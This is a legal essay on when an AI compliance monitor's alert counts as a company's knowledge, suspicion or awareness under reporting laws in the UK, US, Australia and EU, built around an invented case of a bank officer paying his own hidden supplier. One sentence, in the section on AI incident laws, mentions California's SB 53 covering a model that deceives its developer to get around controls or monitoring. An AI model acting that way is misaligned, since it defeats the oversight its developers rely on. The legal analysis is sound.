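# When an AI system's alert counts as its company's knowledge or suspicion

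## An AI system raises an alert: what the company must decide

Many laws require a company to report wrongdoing or danger to a public authority once it "knows" of the matter, "suspects" it or "becomes aware" of it. Legislators were thinking of human minds when they wrote those words, but companies now use software to do the first check of their payments, messages and records. An AI monitor is an AI system that a company runs to look for possible wrongdoing or danger in its own data. Its alerts, which compliance staff also call flags, mark matters for attention and often come with a score. Lawyers have not settled whether an alert can count as the company's own knowledge or suspicion, or from what date.

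Suppose a bank runs an AI monitor over its payments, invoices and staff messages. On day 0, the monitor assigns a score of 0.83 to the possibility that the bank's chief operating officer is approving payments of $240,000 to a supplier that the officer secretly owns. The alert goes into a queue, and an analyst opens it on day 14. On day 30, a second analyst judges the matter suspicious. Did the bank "know" or "suspect" before day 30 and, if so, from which day?

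Day 30 is the easiest date to justify, since by then an employee whose job is to judge such matters had judged this one. There is also a case for day 14, when a person had the material on screen, although opening an alert doesn't mean believing it or even reading it to the end. On day 0 the evidence was already in one place, but nobody had looked at it. The chief operating officer knew the whole story well before day 0, but had every reason to keep the bank from finding out. The choice of date matters because reporting periods are short. If the bank has 30 days to report and the period began on day 0, its time ran out on the day the second analyst reached a view.

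### What an alert contains

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, adopts a definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. This inference separates an AI monitor from older compliance software. An older program might flag every payment above $50,000 to a supplier less than six months old because someone at the bank had decided in advance that such payments deserved a look, and the same payment would always produce the same flag. A monitor built on machine learning derives its patterns from training data instead, so perhaps nobody at the bank ever thought that this mixture of invoices and messages points to a hidden owner. The first analyst cannot always find out why the monitor flagged it, since even the designers of such systems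 may be unable to explain a particular output.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, a proposal for measuring what companies know, argues that a model's raw probability scores, such as the 0.83 here, are not in themselves beliefs that the law should credit. They become useful once someone has calibrated the model, which means checking that they match how often it is right. If the bank's monitor is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 alerts with this score are true, and about 17 concern people who did nothing wrong. To test this, the bank would sort past alerts into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that proved correct. That requires past alerts with known outcomes, and a bank may have investigated very few frauds by senior officers. Without such a test, the analyst can conclude little more from 0.83 than that this alert ranks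 above one with 0.60.

### Why a company needs rules of attribution

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, owe duties and be sued in its own name, separately from its shareholders and staff. But it has no mind of its own, so when a duty depends on what a company knows, a court has to decide which people's knowledge counts as the company's. A rule of attribution is any legal rule that treats a person's act or state of mind as the company's. If an engineer at a car maker reads a test report showing that the brakes fail in the cold, a rule of attribution determines whether the car maker knows it too. Some of these rules cover only people senior enough to stand for the company itself, while others cover ordinary employees doing their jobs, so what the engineer knows may be the company's knowledge for one purpose and not for another.

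All of these rules start from someone's state of mind. Petrin (2026) observes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that corporate liability still rests largely on human acts, knowledge and states of mind. The organs through which a company acts directly must generally be human officials or collective bodies such as the board, and the people whose wrongs it answers for must be humans or other legal entities. A computer program can instead be an instrument through which a company acts. According to the Law Commission, the question is whether the relevant person knew, not whether the AI system "knew".

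An AI monitor is not a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes AI as property under current law, with no rights or duties, and notes that Idaho and Utah deny it personhood by statute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), no AI or other autonomous system anywhere has yet received legal personhood, and even a company's responsibility ultimately leads back to identifiable humans. Blycha, Myint and colleagues are promoting their own registration system for AI agents, but the other writers agree with them on this point.

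So the monitor fits the rules badly, both because it has no accepted mental state to attribute and because it is not among those whose mental states the law attributes to a company. Suppose instead that, in the invented case, a junior employee had reviewed the same payments, invoices and messages, concluded on day 0 that the chief operating officer probably owned the supplier, and left a memo saying so in the same queue. Somebody would then have suspected the officer on day 0, and the dispute would be about whether a junior employee's suspicion counts as the bank's. With the monitor, the bank has the same information on day 0, perhaps better organized, but no person has yet suspected the officer.

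Most writing on AI and corporate liability deals with systems that themselves cause harm, and its conclusions do not apply straightforwardly to alerts. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors without any human check, and the system makes false statements because they bring in more money. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. A prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge, because no employee knew of any particular statement. Recklessness might also be hard to prove, because it requires that the company was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. In the bank's case, by contrast, the software may well have been right, and the staff had not yet reached the same conclusion.

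Petrin thinks real gaps in accountability are probably rare, because harm from an AI system usually traces back to a company's failure in designing, testing or supervising it. He allows two narrow exceptions, one of which is an offence requiring knowledge or intent that the humans and companies behind the system lacked. That exception is broad for reporting duties, because knowledge, suspicion or awareness triggers many of them. A situation that is unusual in accident law therefore arises whenever an alert waits in a queue.

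Some writers would close the gap by changing what company knowledge means. An article in the NYU Journal of Law & Business notes that courts have sometimes added together what several employees know, and suggests that similar reasoning could extend to AI systems built into a firm's decision-making. Perrier would treat a company as actually knowing a fact once it has run a sufficiently fast and well-tested system that establishes it. In his example, a medical device maker's monitoring shows a failure rate of 0.1% against a safety limit of 0.05%. On his account, the company knows of the possible defect when the result comes back, before anyone reads it. These are still proposals, and a bank assessing its position today has to work with rules made for human minds.

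### Four separate questions

The question of when the bank "knew" is really several questions, and an answer to one of them settles less than it seems to.

1. **What does the trigger require?** The trigger is the wording in a law that fixes what someone must know, suspect or receive before a report is due. It may demand actual knowledge. It may demand only suspicion, which in English money-laundering law means thinking that there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. Or it may ask for reason to suspect, an objective test: would the available facts have made a reasonable person in that position suspicious, whether or not anyone was?
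2. **Does the alert meet that requirement?** The bank has a score and some documents. They might be a suspicion, or merely evidence on which a person could form one.
3. **Does the law attribute the result to the company?** Even a suspicion that an analyst plainly holds is hers to begin with, and some rule has to make it the bank's.
4. **Who must then act?** The duty to report may fall on the bank, on an employee or on the reporting officer, the person a firm appoints to receive internal suspicions and decide whether to report them.

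Both sides of a dispute have an interest in skipping steps in the analysis. The bank's lawyer will want to argue that software cannot suspect anything, so the bank suspected nothing until day 30. That argument is reasonable where the trigger requires actual suspicion. It is irrelevant where reason to suspect is enough, because that test concerns the facts available to the bank, and the bank may have had those facts on day 0 whether or not software can suspect anything. A regulator may argue instead that the bank knew on day 0 because its own system flagged the payments then. This treats a score of 0.83 as knowledge, which is doubtful even if a person holds the corresponding belief, and it assumes without argument that the bank knows whatever is on its computers.

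When to attribute a system's knowledge to its company is an old question. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) asked when we can say that an artificial agent knows something, and when we can credit the same knowledge to its principal, the person or company it acts for. These two questions can have different answers. Someone might accept that the monitor "knew" about the supplier in some practical sense but deny that the bank did, because no rule of attribution covers software. It is also possible to treat the bank as knowing what was in its files while thinking it absurd to say that the monitor knew anything.

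Who must act can also be a separate question. If the first analyst grew suspicious on day 14, she may have owed her own report to the reporting officer then, even under a law that did not yet treat the bank as suspicious. Because the alert concerns the chief operating officer, the bank must also make sure that nobody who handles it works under that executive.

### What is at stake

If an alert counted as a company's knowledge or suspicion only after an employee had reviewed it and agreed, a bank could buy a good monitor, hire too few analysts to keep up with it, and delay learning of wrongdoing for as long as it liked. In the invented case, the officer could keep approving payments for a month while the evidence waited for review. Reports would reach the authorities late or not at all, and a bank that reviewed its alerts promptly would take on duties earlier than a careless rival.

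The careless bank might be less safe than it hoped, because AI tools create records by default and opposing parties in litigation can demand them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026) warns that machine-made records of board discussions can later be used, out of context, as evidence of what the board knew. The article is mainly about software that takes notes in meetings, but an alert with a date and a score seems at least as useful to an opposing party. If a court or regulator later decides that the duty arose on day 0, the bank faces penalties for reporting late, with its own log as proof of the date.

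Under English money laundering rules, a bank commits an offence if it carries out a customer's payment while suspecting that the money comes from crime, unless it first reports the suspicion and obtains consent. If every alert immediately counted as a suspicion, payments that went through in the hours before anyone looked at the alert could be criminal. A prudent bank would therefore report every alert and hold the money. The authorities then have seven working days to refuse consent, and a refusal can block the payment for a further 31 days, while the rules against tipping off restrict what the bank may tell the customer. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), in the Court of Appeal, a customer whose bank had reported its suspicions and delayed his payments alleged losses of about $331 million, although the authorities had told his solicitors that he had not been under criminal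 investigation.

False alerts hurt people outside banking too. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law*, a law firm's survey of liability for AI, covers the US Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A hasty report could put the chief operating officer under investigation and end their career over what might turn out to be a confusion between two companies with similar names. Human review only partly guards against this, because people who work with an automated system tend to trust it over other sources of information, a tendency the Law Commission describes as automation bias. An analyst who sees 0.83 at the top of the page may do little more than agree with it.

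A rule that counted every alert as the company's knowledge or suspicion would also give companies a reason to monitor less. The bank could have switched its monitor off, or set it to alert only above 0.90, and nobody would have heard about the supplier on day 0, 14 or 30.

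## Which state of mind the reporting duty requires

Whether the alert mattered on day 0 depends first on the wording of the law that applies to the bank. Laws differ in what triggers the duty to report, and the differences are easiest to see with an alert that nobody has opened. Suppose the alert about the chief operating officer is still in the queue, its score of 0.83 is well calibrated, and the invoices and messages behind it are in the same file. Suppose too that the supplier has its account at the same bank, so the rules on suspicious customers also cover the payments.

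### Suspicion that a person must actually hold

In money-laundering cases, English courts use the definition of suspicion from the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006). Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and claimed wages for people who were not working there. The money went into bank accounts that she operated. The jury acquitted her of obtaining it by deception but convicted her of helping him keep it while "knowing or suspecting" that he had engaged in crime. The trial judge had told the jurors that "any inkling or fleeting thought" about the source of the money would be enough.

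The appeal judges thought those words were liable to mislead. On their definition, a person suspects something only if they see "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", that it is true. Vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion does not have to be clear, firmly grounded or even reasonable. Da Silva's lawyer had argued that Parliament could not have meant to punish people for baseless suspicions. The judges replied that they could not read the words "reasonable grounds" into this section when another section of the same Act included them. They still upheld the conviction, because the misdirection did not make them doubt that it was safe.

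This threshold is low. Few people would call a one-in-ten chance fanciful, so an analyst who reads and accepts a well-calibrated score of 0.10 probably has a suspicion in the *Da Silva* sense, even if the bank's procedures tell her to escalate nothing below 0.50. At 0.83, that is hard to dispute. But the test is about what a person thought of the facts, so a score that nobody read cannot meet it, however likely the facts were.

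The *Da Silva* test comes from a criminal offence of helping someone keep the proceeds of crime, and banks report to avoid committing the modern equivalent. If the bank pays the supplier on day 3, with the alert still unread, it has a good argument that it committed no offence, since nobody suspected anything. If it refuses to pay then because the software has automatically frozen the account, and the supplier sues, the lack of suspicion counts against it. In *Shah*, the Court of Appeal held that a bank relying on its suspicion must prove that it had one. HSBC offered evidence that at least three employees, at successive stages of its reporting process, had suspected each transaction. A bank with only an unread alert would have no such witness. The judges found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input, although they thought the position of a mechanically generated suspicion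 might be less clear in theory.

Suspicion can also go away. Suppose the first analyst opens the alert on day 14 and thinks that the officer may own the supplier, but then honestly drops the idea because a company register shows that the owner is an unrelated person with the same surname. The *Da Silva* judges accepted that a jury in such a case might need a direction that suspicion must be "of a settled nature", though only if there was some reason to think that the defendant had formed a suspicion and then honestly dropped it. A bank that wants to rely on this point would do well to have the analyst record her reasons when she closes the alert.

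An unread alert is even further from meeting a trigger that requires knowledge. The main alternative to actual knowledge is what English judges call blind-eye knowledge. In *Manifest Shipping*, which *Da Silva* quotes, Lord Scott required a firmly grounded suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming them. A head of compliance who hears that an alert concerns the chief operating officer, has good reason to believe it, and tells staff not to open it may have blind-eye knowledge. An analyst who hasn't reached the alert because of a long backlog does not, since even gross negligence is not enough.

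### Suspicion or reason to suspect

The American rule for banks is easier to satisfy. Under *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from illegal activity, the transaction is a way to evade bank reporting rules, or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose.

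Under a "reason to suspect" test, it is hard to decide which facts count. The invoices and messages were in the bank's records before day 0, and anyone who had read them side by side then would have become suspicious. But it would be harsh to conclude that the bank had reason to suspect from the start, because no bank compares every message with every invoice, and a reasonable person in its position would have missed the connection. That excuse is much weaker from day 0, because the monitor had found the connection and put it in a queue that the bank had set up for this purpose. So the alert can matter under an objective test even if it is not itself a suspicion, because it makes the suspicious facts easy to find.

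This argument is plausible, but the regulation does not settle it. The trigger refers only to "the bank", and no provision in the section identifies the people whose suspicion, or whose view of the facts, counts as the bank's. The ground concerning transactions without a lawful purpose complicates the argument because it applies where the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after "examining the available facts", and nobody has examined the facts when an alert is unread. A bank could hardly avoid the duty permanently by refusing to examine the facts, but the drafters seem to have expected a review between the first sign of trouble and the report.

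Bank examiners also expect a human review. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, treats the output of monitoring software as a sign of unusual activity, which staff should then review to determine whether it is suspicious. Similarly, a bank that receives a grand jury subpoena about a customer should review the account, but the subpoena does not by itself oblige the bank to file a report. If a demand from prosecutors does not automatically require a report, a software score presumably doesn't either, though the documents behind the score might. However, the manual is guidance on how to run and inspect a compliance department, and it does not define "reason to suspect".

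The bank in the invented case also has to consider a separate duty, because the suspect is one of its own officers. According to FFIEC, crimes involving insider abuse are reportable in any amount, so the $5,000 minimum does not apply. For national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's rules apply when the bank "detects" a known or suspected federal crime and has a "substantial basis" for identifying an insider as responsible. That wording does not include "reason to suspect", and an unread alert fits it less well. The same payments could therefore be reportable under the general rule before they are under the insider rule.

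The UK also has a duty with an objective alternative, in section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which applies to banks and other businesses in the "regulated sector". A person commits an offence by failing to report when he "knows or suspects", or "has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting", that someone else is engaged in money laundering. The second alternative is a negligence test, so a person who honestly suspected nothing can be guilty. Money laundering includes possessing the proceeds of one's own crime, so an officer who keeps the profits of a fraud on the bank may well be laundering money.

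But unlike the American rule, section 330 also requires that the information providing the reasonable grounds came "to him" in the course of the regulated business. An alert in a shared queue has arguably come to nobody. If the software had assigned the alert to the first analyst by name and emailed it to her, a prosecutor could argue more convincingly that it came to her on day 0, whether or not she read it. Even then, she would have a defence if she neither knew nor suspected and her employer had failed to give her the training that the government specifies. A court would also have to consider whether she followed any relevant Treasury-approved guidance.

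Reporting officers have their own offence in section 331. It has the same two alternatives, but the information must have reached the officer through an internal disclosure under section 330, which describes a disclosure as something a person makes in the course of employment. If the bank's monitor sends alerts straight to the reporting officer, with no analyst in between, section 331 might not apply to those alerts. A prosecutor would then have to rely on section 330, treating the officer like anyone else who receives information in the course of business.

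### Suspicion on reasonable grounds

In Australia a bank must report when it "suspects on reasonable grounds" that, for example, information it has about a service to a customer may be relevant to investigating a crime. The bank must both suspect and have reasonable grounds, whereas under American and British law either is enough. An Australian analyst's hunch therefore doesn't trigger the reporting duty if she can't support it. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency and money-laundering regulator, expects the business to keep watching the customer, investigate further where necessary and keep records. In England the same hunch could be a suspicion under *Da Silva* if she thought there was a real possibility that it was true.

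In the opposite situation, an alert gives good grounds for suspicion, but nobody reads it and nobody suspects anything. AUSTRAC describes reasonable grounds as an objective standard that includes whatever a business knew or "could reasonably be expected to have known". On that reading, the contents of an unread alert can form part of the grounds, but they cannot supply the suspicion that the wording of the reporting duty also requires. The bank may instead have broken its separate duty to monitor customers for unusual transactions, which also carries civil penalties under Australian law.

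Two worked examples in the regulator's guidance start from alerts. In the first, a bank's system flags 12 cash deposits in a month by a single customer, each between $7,000 and $9,900. A member of staff finds that he is a full-time student with a casual job in hospitality and that his account was dormant until the deposits began. He tells her the cash is his salary. She comes to believe that he is laundering money for a criminal network, and the bank then decides that it has reasonable grounds. In the second, a money-transfer firm's system flags five payments of $50 to $250, described as family support, to someone in a country with a high risk of child exploitation. An analyst checks the customer's history and social media, finds no family connection to that country and learns of earlier payments to another country with the same risk. The compliance officer has reasonable grounds only after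 these checks. In both examples, staff learn a good deal beyond what was in the alert, though this doesn't prove that an alert could never be enough.

AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), a reference guide for businesses, describes the duty as arising when "you or anyone in your business or organisation" suspects on reasonable grounds. "Anyone" is broad enough to include the most junior analyst, but the word is not normally used for software. AUSTRAC accepts that software may generate the report, but the report must then identify an individual who is accountable for completing and submitting it. This is the regulator's interpretation, and AUSTRAC acknowledges that the courts have final authority.

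### Awareness, and whose awareness counts

Safety and privacy laws often use the word "aware" instead. That word alone leaves open whose awareness matters, so some legislators have added a deeming rule, which specifies whose awareness, or what receipt of information, counts as the company's awareness.

US medical device law defines in detail the awareness that triggers a duty to report. Under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must report within 30 days after it receives or "otherwise become[s] aware of information, from any source" reasonably suggesting, for instance, that its device may have contributed to a death. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), another part of the Code, says a company becomes aware when "an employee of the entity required to report has acquired information" of this sort. *Medical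 Device Reporting* (2024) has the same wording.

Acquiring information is much easier than suspecting something. An engineer who reads a file on pump failures and doubts all of it has still acquired the information, if it reasonably suggests a reportable event. A manufacturer ordinarily acquires information when any of its employees does. A hospital acquires it only when one of its medical personnel does, a category that includes the employee who receives complaints. More urgent reports depend partly on managers. A manufacturer becomes aware that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health when an employee with certain supervisory or reporting duties realizes this from any information, "including any trend analysis".

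The drafters allowed for trend analysis, the kind of statistical evidence an AI monitor produces, but they still required an employee to become aware of what it shows. According to FDAnews' *Final Guidance Updates, Clarifies Medical Device Reporting Requirements*, a trade report, the Food and Drug Administration also counts contractors and consultants who review complaints for the manufacturer as employees. Nothing in that reading suggests that software counts too. Perrier's device maker, whose monitoring had shown twice the permitted failure rate, would therefore probably not be "aware" under this definition until an employee saw the result.

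The agency's best reply would rest on the word "receive". If a hospital emails a complaint to the manufacturer and an AI monitor files it without anyone reading it, the company has received it in an ordinary sense. But the phrase continues "or otherwise become aware", which suggests that receiving information is one way of becoming aware, and the definition of becoming aware requires an employee. The argument is even weaker for an alert that the company's own software produced from data the company already had, since the company did not receive that alert from anyone.

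The US rule on breaches of health data goes further. *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2026), also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals, health insurers and similar bodies to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that the organization knew of it or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have" known. The rule also treats the organization as knowing whatever a workforce member or agent knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence, unless that person committed the breach. This exception is sensible because people who commit breaches know about them but seldom report them.

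Suppose a hospital's monitor flags a nurse who has opened the records of 40 patients she isn't treating, and nobody reads the alert for three weeks. The nurse's own knowledge doesn't count, and nobody else knows what she did. But a diligent privacy officer would have read the alert within days, so the hospital is treated as having discovered the breach then, regardless of the date its staff record. The monitor doesn't have to be an agent for this to apply, because the rule refers to "any person" who is a workforce member or agent, and the test is what a careful human would have found.

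European data protection law has no comparable provision. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the organization in charge of personal data up to 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator after "having become aware" of a breach, but the GDPR does not define awareness or identify the people who must have it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats an organization as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Article 33 does not say whether a reading on an unwatched screen is enough. A score of 0.95 from a well-tested monitor arguably gives the organization that degree of certainty, although certainty is normally something that people have.

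Companies listed on the Australian stock exchange must immediately disclose information that a reasonable person would expect to affect their share price materially, once they are "aware" of it. Under the listing rules, a company is aware as soon as one of its officers "has, or ought reasonably to have, come into possession of the information" in the course of their duties. Officers are directors and senior managers, so an analyst's knowledge is not enough by itself, but the definition also covers information that an officer should have received. Shareholders relied on it in *Zonia v Commonwealth Bank*, a 2024 Federal Court case about the bank not disclosing that it had failed to report more than 50,000 large cash deposits to AUSTRAC on time. Whether an unread alert made a company aware would depend on whether an officer doing the job properly would have received its contents. That is more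 likely for a chief risk officer who gets weekly summaries of high-scoring alerts than for a director who sees the compliance figures once a quarter.

Employees, medical personnel, workforce members and officers are all people, so an AI monitor does not count as one of them, however accurate it is. If a deeming rule covers only what these people know, as the device definition does, it may not cover an alert that no one has seen. If the rule also sets a standard of diligence, the regulator can rely on an unread alert by showing that someone should have read it.

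### Receipt of information

American consumer product law comes closest to imposing a reporting duty that requires no state of mind. Under section 2064(b) of title 15 of the US Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer that "obtains information" reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The duty does not depend on whether the company believes the information. A toy maker that receives a convincing laboratory report about a choking hazard has obtained such information even if it thinks the laboratory is wrong.

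The Commission's regulations treat a company as having obtained the information when it reaches an official or employee who "may reasonably be expected to be capable of appreciating the significance" of it, even if that person doesn't actually appreciate it. A product engineer who skims the laboratory report and misses its significance is enough, while a warehouse worker who signs for the envelope probably is not. An AI monitor is neither an official nor an employee, even though it might be better than the engineer at recognizing a pattern of choking incidents in customer reviews.

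The regulations also treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to establish the truth of complaints, including what a reasonably quick investigation would have found. An alert that draws together 15 complaints about the same toy is a strong reason to investigate, and the complaints probably were one even before the alert. The Commission would therefore have a good case against the toy maker even if nobody had read the alert, although it would have to argue about how quickly a careful company would have investigated.

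### The new AI incident laws

Laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents are recent enough that their drafters could have considered AI monitors, which the developers covered by these laws are likely to use on their own models. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Software that scans the model's activity logs may well be the first to detect such deception. But the law contains no deeming rule, so it is unclear whether a developer discovers the deception when its software flags it or when an employee looks at the alert.

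The health-data rule shows that American drafters know how to treat a breach as discovered on the day diligence would have revealed it. The California legislature did not do so, which is an argument for requiring actual discovery. But "discovery" sometimes includes what a person should have found, and the US Supreme Court read it that way in *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010), which involved the time limit for securities fraud claims. That case concerned when victims must sue, and the judges drew on a long history of special rules for concealed fraud, so it only modestly supports starting a developer's reporting period with an unread alert.

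The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from "learning of" the incident or from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A developer could not have gained time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from those facts. But the 72 hours started only once it had learned them, and the bill did not specify who had to learn them. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, and developers have to work from the amended text.

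Article 73 of the EU's AI Act refers to several states of mind. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after it has "established" a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware. Establishing a link normally takes an investigation, so an unread alert is unlikely to do that. The alert might make the provider aware of the incident, but the article, like California's law, has no rule on whose awareness counts. The drafters of all these laws could have copied a deeming rule from product safety or health privacy law. Because they didn't, courts and regulators will have to apply general rules of attribution, which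 were developed for human employees.

### One unread alert under each trigger

For each row of the table, we assume that the alert is accurate, has its supporting documents attached, and concerns the sort of matter that the law covers. We also assume that no person has opened the alert.

| Trigger | Does the unread alert meet it? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual suspicion: English money-laundering offences, as defined in *Da Silva* | No. Nobody yet thinks that there is a real possibility of crime. | Fairly certain, though *Shah* left mechanically generated suspicion open in theory |
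| Suspicion or reason to suspect: US bank rule | Probably, if the documents would make a reasonable reviewer suspicious. | Moderately; the rule does not settle which facts count as the bank's |
| Suspicion or reasonable grounds: section 330, UK | Perhaps. The grounds exist, but the information may not have "come to" anyone. | Uncertain; an alert assigned to a named analyst is a stronger case |
| Suspicion on reasonable grounds: Australia | No. There may be grounds, but there is no suspicion. The bank may have broken its duty to monitor. | Fairly certain on the wording |
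| Awareness of an employee: US medical devices | Probably not, unless "receive" covers information that no employee has seen. | Moderately |
| Knowledge or reasonable diligence: US health data | Yes, from the day on which a diligent person would have learned of the breach. | Fairly certain in principle; the date is open to dispute |
| Awareness without a deeming rule: GDPR | Unclear. | Uncertain |
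| Awareness of an officer: Australian listing rules | Only if an officer ought reasonably to have come into possession of the contents. | Depends on how the company passes alerts upwards |
| Obtaining information: US consumer products | Not by receipt alone, but probably through the duty to take due care. | Moderately |
| Discovery or awareness of an AI incident: California and the EU | Unclear. Neither law identifies whose discovery or awareness counts. | Uncertain |

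## Whether the alert is itself a suspicion

A law that requires actual suspicion covers an unread alert only if the alert is itself a suspicion. English judges came close to ruling on this question in *Shah*, the case about HSBC's delayed payments, where the customer argued that a computer program cannot suspect anything.

### The argument in *Shah*

In July 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million from Crédit Agricole to HSBC in London. On 20 September he told HSBC to send it back. HSBC reported a suspicion the next day and transferred the money only on 3 October, after the authorities had consented. It delayed three more of his instructions over the following months, including one to pay $7,282.50 to a former employee. Shah believed that the former employee then told the Zimbabwean police about a money-laundering suspicion, and he blamed HSBC when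 the authorities there seized his investments.

HSBC replied that it had suspected the money came from crime. Without accusing the bank of bad faith, Shah's lawyers offered four possible reasons why its suspicion did not count: it was irrational, the bank's own negligence had caused it, it was mistaken, or a computer program had generated it automatically. In the last case, they said, no human being would have held the suspicion, so it would fall outside the statute.

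Mr Justice Hamblen gave the first judgment, in the High Court in January 2009. He said the argument about computers "may well be correct" if no human had held a suspicion. He did not have to decide the point, because HSBC had evidence that its staff had suspected every transaction. He also thought such a case was never realistically likely to arise, since human decisions would inevitably be involved in making a disclosure. He dismissed the claim over the delayed payments.

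Lord Justice Longmore gave the main judgment in the Court of Appeal the following year. He agreed that the arguments about irrationality, negligence and mistake had no reasonable prospect of success, but said the position of a mechanically generated suspicion "may be less clear in theory". He presumably meant less clear than those three arguments, so he seems to have thought this one stronger, though he did not accept it. He still ruled it out of the case, because HSBC's evidence excluded the possibility that the suspicion had been generated mechanically. Shah won on a different point, that HSBC would have to prove its staff had suspected him, and the case went to trial in 2012.

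Both judges' remarks about computers are obiter, meaning that the result did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them. HSBC's evidence was that its employees had suspected Shah, which defeated the argument whatever the law says about computer programs. A judge hearing the invented bank's case would still take the remarks seriously, and they give slight support to the view that only a human can hold a suspicion.

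The judges put the point aside because they doubted that a report could reach the authorities without human involvement. That doubt is relevant when a customer sues over a report, as Shah did, but not when a prosecutor accuses a bank of ignoring an alert. In that case the bank has made no report, and possibly no human was involved.

Longmore had already written about suspicion in the Court of Appeal's *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006). A company that traded in mobile phones told NatWest to pay £235,000 to a supplier. On the same day, a Swiss buyer paid £215,200 into the company's account from the Netherlands Antilles. NatWest refused to pay the supplier, and its solicitors later disclosed that it had made a report. The company's barrister complained that banks could too easily assert groundless suspicions if mobile phones and an offshore account were all they needed. Longmore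 answered that suspicion is a subjective fact, that the bank employee "either suspects or he does not", and that the suspicion needs no reasonable grounds.

The judgment does not discuss software, and its reasoning is hard to apply to it. Longmore thought cross-examining the employee would be almost pointless, because any judge would be very likely to believe an employee who confirmed having a suspicion. A monitor cannot confirm that it had a suspicion. An engineer could prove that it assigned a score of 0.83 on day 0, but the parties would still argue about whether that score is a suspicion in law.

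The Court of Appeal also decided in *K Ltd* that the *Da Silva* definition of suspicion should apply in civil cases as well as criminal ones. So a bank cannot easily argue that an alert counts as its suspicion when a supplier sues over a frozen payment, but not when a prosecutor asks about flagged payments that went out before anyone had read the alert.

### Reports that no employee has checked

Within six years of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Shah*, Google was sending an American reporting centre material that no employee had looked at. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires companies that run email and similar services to report apparent child sexual abuse images as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of the facts. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Companies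 do not have to look for such images, but Google does, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and identical files give the same string.

The facts of *United States v. Wilson* (2021), decided by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, show how such a report can come about. On 4 June 2015 Google's system matched four files attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account, generated a report and sent it to NCMEC with the files. No one at Google had opened them, and no one at NCMEC did either. An agent on a San Diego police task force was the first person to look at them, without a warrant. The court held that his search was unlawful and set aside Wilson's conviction.

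So a report can reach the authorities before anyone has looked at the material, although Hamblen thought human involvement inevitable. He was partly right, because people had taken part earlier. Google's lawyers train employees to recognize illegal images and sort them into four categories. According to Google's evidence, which the U.S. District Court quoted when it heard the case, at least one employee views each image before the company adds its hash to the list. When the system later matches what appears to be another copy of the image, it relies on that employee's judgment.

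The alert about the chief operating officer does not depend on an earlier judgment of that kind, because nobody at the bank had ever decided that these payments were corrupt or that this combination of invoices and messages was a sign of corruption. Some bank alerts are closer to a hash match. Suppose an analyst concluded last month that an account belonged to a money launderer, and the bank's software now flags every new payment to it. One can fairly argue that her suspicion already covers those payments, even before she hears of them.

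Even for hash matches, the link to a person's judgment depends on how exact the matching is. EPIC's *United States v. Wilson*, a page about the privacy group's brief in related California proceedings, questions whether Google had shown that its algorithm is accurate and detects only images that employees have already viewed. The Ninth Circuit similarly found Google's description of the process vague and was not satisfied that the images were exact duplicates. If the software also matches images that are merely similar, the company may be reporting a different image from the one an employee judged.

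*Wilson* is less helpful on whether Google knew anything, because the appeal was about the agent's search and the judges did not have to decide whether the reporting duty had arisen. They did describe the report as one that federal law required, and the law requires a report only after the company has actual knowledge. Read literally, that implies Google had actual knowledge of files nobody had opened. The report itself doesn't show that Google had this knowledge, since a company can report more than it must. Congress reworded the duty in the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*, with actual knowledge as the trigger, but did not settle the question either.

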